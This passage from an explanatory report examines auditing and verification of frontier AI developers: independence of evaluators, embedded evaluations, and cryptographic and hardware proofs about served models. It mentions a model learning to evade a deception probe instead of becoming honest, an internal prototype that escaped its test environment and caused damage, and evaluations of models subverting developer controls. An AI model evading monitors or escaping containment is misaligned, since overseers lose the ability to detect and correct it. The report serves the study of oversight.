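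Seth and Sankarapu do not think these methods can verify the absence of hidden objectives yet either. Researchers train a probe on examples of deception that they have arranged, and a real hidden objective may not resemble those examples. If the developer has used the same probe in training, the model may have learned to avoid triggering the probe instead of learning to be honest. More ambitious attempts to explain what each part of a model does are hindered by superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. One popular technique for separating these concepts has done worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and Google DeepMind has moved towards less ambitious methods.

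Outside auditors also rarely have the access they need to use these methods. Companies fear that somebody will steal the weights. Apollo Research takes this concern seriously but thinks other industries have solved it. It suggests that outsiders inspect the sensitive details of how a company trained a model and publish only their conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu make two modest proposals. They would add probes and before-and-after-training comparisons to the voluntary testing that companies already allow, and they would limit how much weight laws give to tests of behaviour. For now, a careful auditor can report that she looked for a hidden objective with the best tools available and did not find one.

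### Why findings expire

An audit describes a company and its models as they were when the auditor looked. METR's spring review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By the time METR published it on 8 May, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review expressly excluded. The November review covered models as of 15 July, almost four months earlier. Both reviews may be accurate without covering the model that worries people when they read them.

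An audit finding can also become outdated while the model stays the same. The developer may rewrite the model's standing instructions, relax a filter, connect the model to new tools or send some users' questions to a different model. The UK government's AI Security Institute suggests testing again after significant changes, such as adding web search, lengthening the model's memory for text or training it further for a specialised field. It also suggests retesting after developments outside the company, since new software may let an existing model do more.

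Suppose a particular finding has a 5% chance each week of being overturned by some change. The chance that it still holds is 0.95^13 ≈ 51% after three months and 0.95^52 ≈ 7% after a year. The 5% is invented, and the real figure will vary between findings because how a board supervises safety may not change for years, while a filter can change overnight.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to check different things at different intervals. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and leave the fastest-changing parts to automatic monitoring. They would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. At AAL-2, auditors would also check that customers are using the model that was examined, by comparing statistical patterns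 in the answers. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 suit the slow-changing parts of a company but are a poor fit for claims about a model's behavior, which may be out of date before the audit report is finished.

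## Who controls the auditor, and must the company act on the findings?

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace the auditor if it dislikes the findings. This can weaken audits even when auditors are honest, because companies tend to keep the ones who give them the benefit of the doubt. Some auditors also sell the company other services and risk losing that income too. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million a year for auditing and another $27 million for other services.

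### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who controls the auditor comes from a two-year randomised trial among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was about 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

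The trial covered 473 factories. For 233 of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues changed the rules in four ways:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

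Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement can't be explained only by better auditors replacing worse ones. The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Because the four changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each contributed, but back-checks gave auditors a clear reason to be honest. If an auditor falsified ten readings, the chance that an engineer would repeat at least one of them was 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

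An AI auditor who depends on her client has the same incentive to be lenient, but the remedies are harder to copy. A second engineer can hold a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. No such limit exists for how well a company must monitor its AI agents, and two competent, honest auditors could disagree about whether it does so well enough. Back-checks also work best when there are many readings to sample. An auditor who writes one report a year would face only a 20% chance of a back-check, and most of the engineers who could repeat her work already work for an AI company or one of her few competitors.

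The Gujarat regulator could also shut a factory down. The dirtiest factories presumably cleaned up because honest reports exposed them to that risk, so better audits might have changed little if nobody had been able to act on them.

The biggest difference is that an AI company can influence its evaluators without paying them. Evaluators need the company's permission to see anything that isn't public, so it can punish a harsh report by giving them less access next time. It can also offer them jobs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* criticizes AI companies for having in many cases paid the groups that review them and lured away their staff with better pay. A central pool would address the fees but not the access or job offers.

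Evaluators may also have biases that don't come from the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator with that belief might be too harsh, or might be more motivated to look for problems. Using several evaluators with different backers would help more with this kind of bias than changing who pays them.

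### The September pledges and the White House accord

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for weeks or months and use its internal systems. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI companies to give such teams "employee-like access". Rubio-Licht (2026) explains in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that the teams would check whether a company was following its own safety practices. Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that both companies also promised to let evaluators publish without editorial control, apart from limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged material.

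On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, maintain internal controls, bring in outsiders to assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord resembles the White House commitments of 2023 in that respect.

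The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor might be expected to apply.

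| Promise | Position in early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for embedded evaluators | Anthropic announced such access for a METR team in October | The public can see little of the evidence behind METR's November findings |
| OpenAI: the same | Four pilot projects, each limited to certain models or questions | Access like an employee's, and a date for it |
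| Both: evaluators publish without editorial control | OpenAI's evaluators write their own reports, but it can ask for redactions | A neutral party to settle disputes |
| Accord: outside assessment of controls | Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December | A date for finishing, and a definition of an auditor |
| Accord: review by an independent board committee | Each company will "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January | A duty to do anything afterwards |

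Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One of them might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from the stricter rules on qualifications she recommends, but her complaint is still fair. The December deadlines did not fix the problem, because a company that signs a contract with almost any outside firm on 31 December can say it has hired an external auditor.

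### What OpenAI's evaluators can see

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

The four have different jobs. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire analyses models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which seems closer to consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz cites a report that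 OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many records from past training and tests, though Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves each staff member and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

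Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of access to messages is a serious restriction because the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in did so in writing. An evaluator who could read messages might have found similar warnings without anyone having to approach her.

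OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Starting with limited access is reasonable for a company that has never given outsiders this much, and Transluce already plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" is vague, since most employees can't see everything either. But an ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without the company's permission, and by that modest standard OpenAI had not kept the pledge by early December. Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI can still say it is working toward it.

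Apollo soon complained that even the agreed scope had shrunk. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the disagreement partly because Apollo insisted on the right to describe its working conditions in public.

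### Who decides what gets published

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators editorial independence, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which summarises the Reuters report, says that Anthropic acknowledged approving reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

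AI companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to their rivals. They have some reason to, because METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and someone who has spent months watching how one company trains its models will remember some of it when working with the other. The public also has an interest in secrecy. If an evaluator published a method that greatly speeds up AI research, every developer could use it, including careless ones.

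Reuters describes two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might be temporarily barred from the others. But engineers will be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is listening. And if the ban covered whole organisations instead of individuals, OpenAI's four evaluators could serve only four of the accord's six signatories at once.

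Secrecy is hardest to handle when a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For example, the size of a speed-up in AI research is commercially valuable, but METR also needed it to judge whether Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

OpenAI's agreements partly address this by letting evaluators report on redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. These rights are useful because readers should trust the company a little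 less if they learn that withheld records kept an evaluator from reaching a conclusion.

The restriction on internal models is worse. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype. If Transluce had been at OpenAI in June under these terms and had seen the prototype escaping from its test environment, it could not have told the public. It could have told the company and the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee, which receives Transluce's complete findings and can halt a release. Telling the committee would still have been an improvement on the employees' warnings, which went to executives.

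Delays are easier to defend than permanent redactions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, give the company time to fix problems before a report comes out. Security researchers have long given software makers time to fix flaws, often 90 days, because early publication helps attackers. The deadline has to be set in advance, or the company can avoid publication by never finishing the repair.

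Announcing an audit before it starts also makes it harder for a company to publish only the flattering results. Since OpenAI has named its four evaluators, people will notice if one of the reports never appears.

### The Belfer Center study

A published finding achieves little if the company ignores it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence that companies had responded to such findings. They collected 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation groups from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings.

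Many of these findings were reassuring or did not concern a particular company. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as safety hazards under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate.

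Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings that the study counted as having no response. To count as a response, a company's action had to be a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to describe it publicly and explicitly connect it to the evaluator's finding. A company might fix a flaw without saying so because describing the repair would help attackers, because its own staff had already found the flaw, or because its lawyers did not want to admit that the flaw had existed.

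Companies documented responses to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, but they may have acted on many more. The result would be 14% if they had acted on 70% of the findings and credited the evaluator for only one in five of those, or if they had acted on 14% and credited the evaluator every time. The study is consistent with either case, so it is a better measure of how much outsiders can verify than of how much companies do.

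That still weakens the case for audits as a substitute for trust, because an outsider who reads that a model helps people write malicious software usually cannot find out whether the developer did anything about it. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on government policy, and only one led to binding government action.

### Paying and assigning auditors

The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that AI companies finance an independent non-profit grantmaker, so that evaluators don't take money directly from the companies they evaluate. The grantmaker would pay and certify evaluators and fund research on how to test models. The companies would also have to disclose what they have paid reviewers and on what terms. The companies could afford the audits. At the earlier estimate of about $1 million for a moderately thorough audit, auditing each of the accord's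 six signatories once a year would cost about $6 million.

If contributions are voluntary, though, a company that dislikes the grantmaker's choices can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent this. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accountants, gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, so none of them can withhold its share in protest.

Someone other than the company could also choose the auditor, as in Gujarat. The US Senate tried this with credit ratings in 2010, when it voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage bond. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies paid by the sellers of these bonds had given high ratings to some that later collapsed. The final law left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up the board.

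Purely random assignment would work poorly for AI audits for now, because few groups can do them and those groups specialise in different risks. A random draw could assign an expert on biological weapons to audit a company's computer security. An outside body could instead list qualified evaluators for each subject and choose one from the list. The company could object to an evaluator with a real conflict of interest, but not to one known for being strict. This would still stop the company from repeatedly choosing whichever evaluator had been most lenient. It would work only if the evaluator also had a right of access, because otherwise the company could accept the assignment and then withhold everything the evaluator needed to see.

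OpenAI has agreed rules with its evaluators on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, according to the outline of OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A cooling-off period stops someone from moving directly between an auditor and the company it audits. Since 2002, American law has barred an accounting firm from auditing a listed company for a year if one of the company's top financial officers has come from the firm's audit team. Without such a rule, an evaluator who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to please the company, and a review of their contract wouldn't reveal it. But AI evaluation is a small field, and a year's wait may lead some people to join a developer directly instead of becoming evaluators. A short, paid cooling-off period is probably the best compromise.

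### Who checks the auditors

Enron's collapse also led Congress to create the accounting oversight board. Companies still choose and pay their accountants, but the board inspects some of their audits. In about 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the accountants had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board looks for risky ones. But the figure still shows that accountants need supervision even after a century of agreed standards, and AI evaluators have neither supervision nor agreed standards. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, so it is more urgent to decide who will check the auditors.

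Desai recommends accreditation and independent review of assessors' work. Accreditation would make it harder to pass off a friendly consultant as an auditor, but it could also shut out groups like METR and Transluce if the rules favoured large assurance firms like Schellman. The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation that could fund and certify evaluators, set rules and enforce them. According to Rubio-Licht, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis suggested a standards body modelled on the one that American stockbrokers run for themselves. An industry body has the expertise and can act quickly, but its members share an interest in lenient standards, so a government agency needs the power to reject its rules.

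That agency needs to be independent as well. The obvious candidate in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office. A president who wants American companies to stay ahead of China might not welcome a finding that one of them should stop. No arrangement of supervisors removes this problem entirely, but it helps if several bodies can act separately. State attorneys general and the European Commission, for example, do not answer to the White House.

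### A duty to respond

None of these reforms would make a company act on what an honest auditor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She wants companies to be required to fix deficiencies, and evaluators to have channels for reporting failed checks to people outside the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. That access would be valuable, but requiring it is different from requiring companies to fix the problems evaluators find.

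A law could require a company to obey its auditor. Stopping a release until the problem is fixed is clearly justified when the danger is severe and well established, such as a model that reliably helps people build biological weapons. But auditors are sometimes wrong. If every adverse finding could stop a release, companies would fight each one, and auditors might hesitate to report anything uncertain. Auditors would also be making decisions that nobody had chosen them to make.

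American transport safety has a milder rule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't order anyone to follow them. When it addresses one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt it. The board publishes its recommendations and tracks the replies, so anyone can see which recommendations an official rejected and why.

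An AI company could have a similar duty to answer each significant finding within 90 days. It would have to say what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, and let the evaluator test any repair. It could give sensitive details to a regulator and publish a shorter version. This would cost much less than an audit, and it would answer most of the question that Casper and his co-authors could not, because outsiders could tell whether the company had made a repair. In California, a large developer that lied about a catastrophic risk in its answer could already face a penalty under SB 53. The company could still give a bad reason for doing nothing, but it would have to publish that reason, so its customers, its insurers and the evaluator could read it.

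## Can hardware and cryptography prove a claim without revealing secrets?

An honest developer often can't show outsiders the evidence for its claims. If it published a model's weights, competitors could copy the model and criminals could train away its refusals. Its training data may include customers' private text, and its code is a trade secret. Cryptography and secure hardware can prove some claims about secret material without disclosing it, which is why the 2020 report on verifiable claims recommended better security features in AI chips.

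A developer may claim that the model it serves to customers is the one an auditor tested, and this claim matters to anyone who relies on the audit. Customers have some reason to doubt it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study of 31 commercial services that ran Meta's Llama models, which found that the answers from 11 did not match those from the original weights. A service may have compressed the model to save money without meaning to deceive anyone, but its customers still get a different model.

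Researchers could detect the mismatch because anyone can download Llama and compare. A customer of a closed model has no original to compare against. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), she can only compare the service's answers with its past answers. She may learn from this that something has changed, but not which model she had before or has now.

### Committing to a secret

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string. To commit to a model, a developer picks a long random number r and publishes H(model, r), the hash of the model and r together. The developer can later reveal the model and r to an inspector, who recomputes the hash. If the result matches, the developer has not altered the model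 since publishing the hash.

The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. Without it, if a company published the hash of "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

If the auditor publishes the hash of the model she tested, she can later hash the file on the company's servers, and a match proves that the company still has the audited model. It doesn't prove that the company uses that model to serve customers. A commitment also doesn't make its contents true, since a company can commit to a false test report. It could also commit to ten test plans and later reveal only the one that went best, so each commitment needs a public date and a description of what it covers.

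### Hardware that signs a statement

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a processor. The chip encrypts the area's memory to stop the computer's operator from reading or changing what happens there. A customer can find out what is running in it through attestation:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip hashes the software it loads.
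3. The chip signs that hash with its key. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the signature, and compares the hash with that of software an expert has inspected.
5. If both are right, it encrypts her request so that only this protected area can read it.

These steps prove that a genuine chip has loaded a particular program. If the program runs only a model whose hash matches the auditor's, the customer also learns that the audited model is producing her answers. She has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program, but nobody has to show her the weights.

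*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete audit designed around this idea. The developer sends its encrypted model into a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions. Neither sees the other's material, so the developer can't train its next model on the questions. The TEE releases only an overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log. When a customer uses the model, another TEE checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer together with the customer's request and the audit score.

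Their prototype ran a compressed version of a small Llama model on Amazon's cloud. It worked but produced only about two tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of this 48-fold difference arose because the TEE could not use an AI chip. On a general-purpose processor without a TEE, the cost was $2.61, so the TEE itself roughly doubled it.

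Schnabl and colleagues expected AI chips with built-in TEEs to cut the total overhead to about five times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites much lower overhead for one such chip, Nvidia's H100, which lost 2.9% of its output when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% when handling one. For models that fit on such chips, overhead is no longer a strong objection.

However, the design lets a developer have a compressed copy of a model audited and then serve the original, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original but no proof that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed copy answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original, although the two runs also differed in other settings. A developer that wants to prove it serves the audited model should have the auditor test the version it sells.

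### When the suspect owns the machine

Attestation fails if somebody steals a chip's secret key. The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack called TEE.Fail, in which researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers. The stolen keys also let them defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

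The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers. But the suspect here is the developer, which owns the servers or rents them from a business partner. It could use a stolen key to sign a statement that the audited model was running while it served a cheaper one. Attestation is therefore good protection against mistakes, such as an engineer loading the wrong version, but an outsider also needs seals, cameras or a data centre run by somebody else to guard against a determined developer.

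Apple has used attestation since 2024 to support a privacy promise. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone, the phone sends it to Apple's servers. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that these servers delete the data after answering and that even its own staff cannot read it. The servers have to decrypt each request to process it because computing directly on encrypted data is still impractical for large language models, as the security firm Trail of Bits explains in *PCC* (2024). The firm calls Apple's design "exceptional".

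Apple publishes the server software for researchers to inspect and lists the hash of every version in a public log, from which it can't remove an entry unnoticed. An iPhone sends data only to servers that attest to running a listed version, whereas a normal privacy policy lets customers complain after a breach. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so an engineer can't look at customers' data even in an emergency. Researchers who find a way in can earn up to $1 million, according to AppleInsider.

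The check has gaps. Apple may take up to 90 days to publish a software version after listing it, so phones can send data to software that no outsider has read, though Apple could not later deny having run it. Apple also makes the iPhone that checks the servers.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel and Nvidia chips. For components that could leak data, Apple now requires attestations that depend on two independent manufacturers, so one manufacturer's stolen key would not be enough to pass. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the first users had to take some of them on faith.

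### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a woman wants to convince him that they differ. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that they differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

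To prove that a model produced an output, the developer writes the computation as a long list of equations and commits to all the numbers in them. It then answers random questions about the equations. The mathematics spreads out any error, so a false number almost certainly leads to a wrong answer, and random masks hide the real values. In practice the developer computes the questions from a hash of its own commitment, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the developer.

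With such a proof, the customer knows that a model with the auditor's hash gives this answer to her request, and she doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. She still needs the audit, because a proof about a hash doesn't show that the model behind it is any good. Song describes an attack in which a provider fills a nominally large model with weights that contribute almost nothing, and can still truthfully prove that its answers came from that model.

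The obstacle is the computing time that proofs require, although it is falling fast. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes per proof for models of at most 13 billion parameters. In 2026, FlashProve handled a 400-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (2026) puts its proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token per active parameter, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM on an older chip. But Song reports that a FlashProve proof still takes about 72 times as long as the model needs to read the same text. A developer that proved every answer would probably spend far more on proofs than on answers.

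These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one that produced the customer's answer, because they use whole-number arithmetic while real services use rounded decimals. The two can occasionally produce different words, so an honest developer might be unable to prove an answer it really gave.

### Checking a sample

Song deals with the rounding problem by checking random parts of the service's actual computation, within a tolerance. Proving one answer from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters still took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as producing it, so the plan is to prove at most 1% of answers. That could be enough to deter systematic cheating. Suppose a developer secretly used a cheaper model for 300 answers, committed to all its answers, and then had to prove a random 1% chosen by someone else. The chance that at least one of the 300 would be chosen is 1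 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But on the default settings, a developer can skip almost half the computation behind each answer and still pass, and stricter settings make the proofs require more computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that trades some secrecy for speed. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the developer's commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The customer then checks a small part of the computation, which requires receiving some of the model's weights.

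*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that combines hashes, TEEs and random checks. It is designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model (train it further on the customer's data) and run it, while the company keeps the weights. A model computes in layers, each passing numbers to the next. The company divides the layers into blocks, records the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes. A TEE at the company then recomputes those blocks and compares the results with the record. It needs to hold only one block at a time, so the model can be much larger than the TEE's memory.

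If the company had published the audited model's hash beforehand, a customer could use AFTUNE to check whether that model had produced a particular answer. On two language models, the larger with 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE's recording slowed answers by 4–15% and fine-tuning by 11–36%.

A customer is more likely to catch cheating that is spread across many blocks. If a company tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and she checks ten, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would give her an 87% chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps. But if the company altered a tenth of the model's parameters in a single step, she could have only a 50% chance of catching it even if she checked half the blocks.

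Rounding is a problem here too, because different chips round differently and the TEE has to tolerate small discrepancies. At bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in AI, the tolerance needed for checking answers was wide enough to hide deliberate manipulation. The more precise float32 format fixed this, but a company that serves its model at low precision would have to change how it runs the model.

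### Claims about training

An auditor may also want to know how the developer trained the model, for instance whether the training data included her test questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that this is much harder to prove than a single answer because training takes a long time and involves randomness, and each step depends on the ones before it.

A developer can keep a training record by saving the weights at regular intervals and committing to them, along with the code, the random choices and the data in the order it was used. The auditor picks a few stretches at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks whether she gets nearly the same weights. If she does, and the last copy has the same hash as the audited model, she has good evidence that the model came from the recorded process. She can then search the recorded data for her questions.

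Spot checks work better when the checker knows where to look. In Jin and colleagues' calculations, a customer who checked 20% of all blocks at random had a 36% chance of discovering that a company had replaced a tenth of the training data. Checking 10% of the blocks where data entered the model raised the chance to 98%. But this customer had supplied the data and could hash it herself. When a developer trains its own model, no outsider has a copy of the data, so an accurate record may show only that the developer trained on the bad data it intended to use.

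Zero-knowledge proofs of training would let a developer prove claims about training without showing anyone the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that a proof covering 512 tokens took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a training run of 10 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 years of machine time, so for now the method is useful only for spot checks. *Training Witnesses* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of showing that a developer did not use certain data, since statistical tests can usually show only that it did.

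### Counting the computing power

A training record doesn't help if the developer trained another model and kept no record of it. Compute accounting can reveal a large omission. A data centre lists its chips and everything they did, and an inspector verifies as many entries as she can. She then calculates whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Over 90 days they can do

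50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

The company must account for about 36% of its chip time to show that it hasn't secretly trained a model with 10^26 operations, which is California's threshold. If the chips were actually 50% more efficient than the inspector assumed, that share would rise to 57%. The inspector also has to make sure that the company didn't split the training run across two accounting periods.

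The same method can't detect small jobs. Further training that takes 10^22 operations, which could be plenty to remove a model's refusals, would occupy these chips for about eight minutes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors check a company's list of declared computing jobs by rerunning some of them. The inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the company's secrets, which the paper calls "a tall order".

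### Six layers of checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider how rival governments could check each other's large AI projects. They divide the task into confirming that declared work follows the rules and confirming that there is no undeclared work. They propose six layers of checks.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 | Main difficulty |
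|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common | Current chips may be too insecure, and inspectors may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | Engineers still have to develop or select them | Showing that the chips did only the declared work |
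| Physical sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to compare with the declared work | Engineers still have to develop or select them | A cheat could design code and data to fool a partial repeat |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Nearly ready | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Agencies look for violations by their usual methods | Already in use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

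Several imperfect layers can be much better than one. If a violator has a 30% chance of getting past each of three independent layers, it has only a 2.7% chance of getting past all three. If one corrupt supplier could defeat two of the layers together, the chance would rise to 9%.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build all six, but expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise found that most mechanisms needed years of work. They point out that access can often replace technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Both papers focus on hostile governments. A company has fewer resources for deception, so simpler checks may be enough if it lets inspectors in.

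### Chips that enforce a deadline

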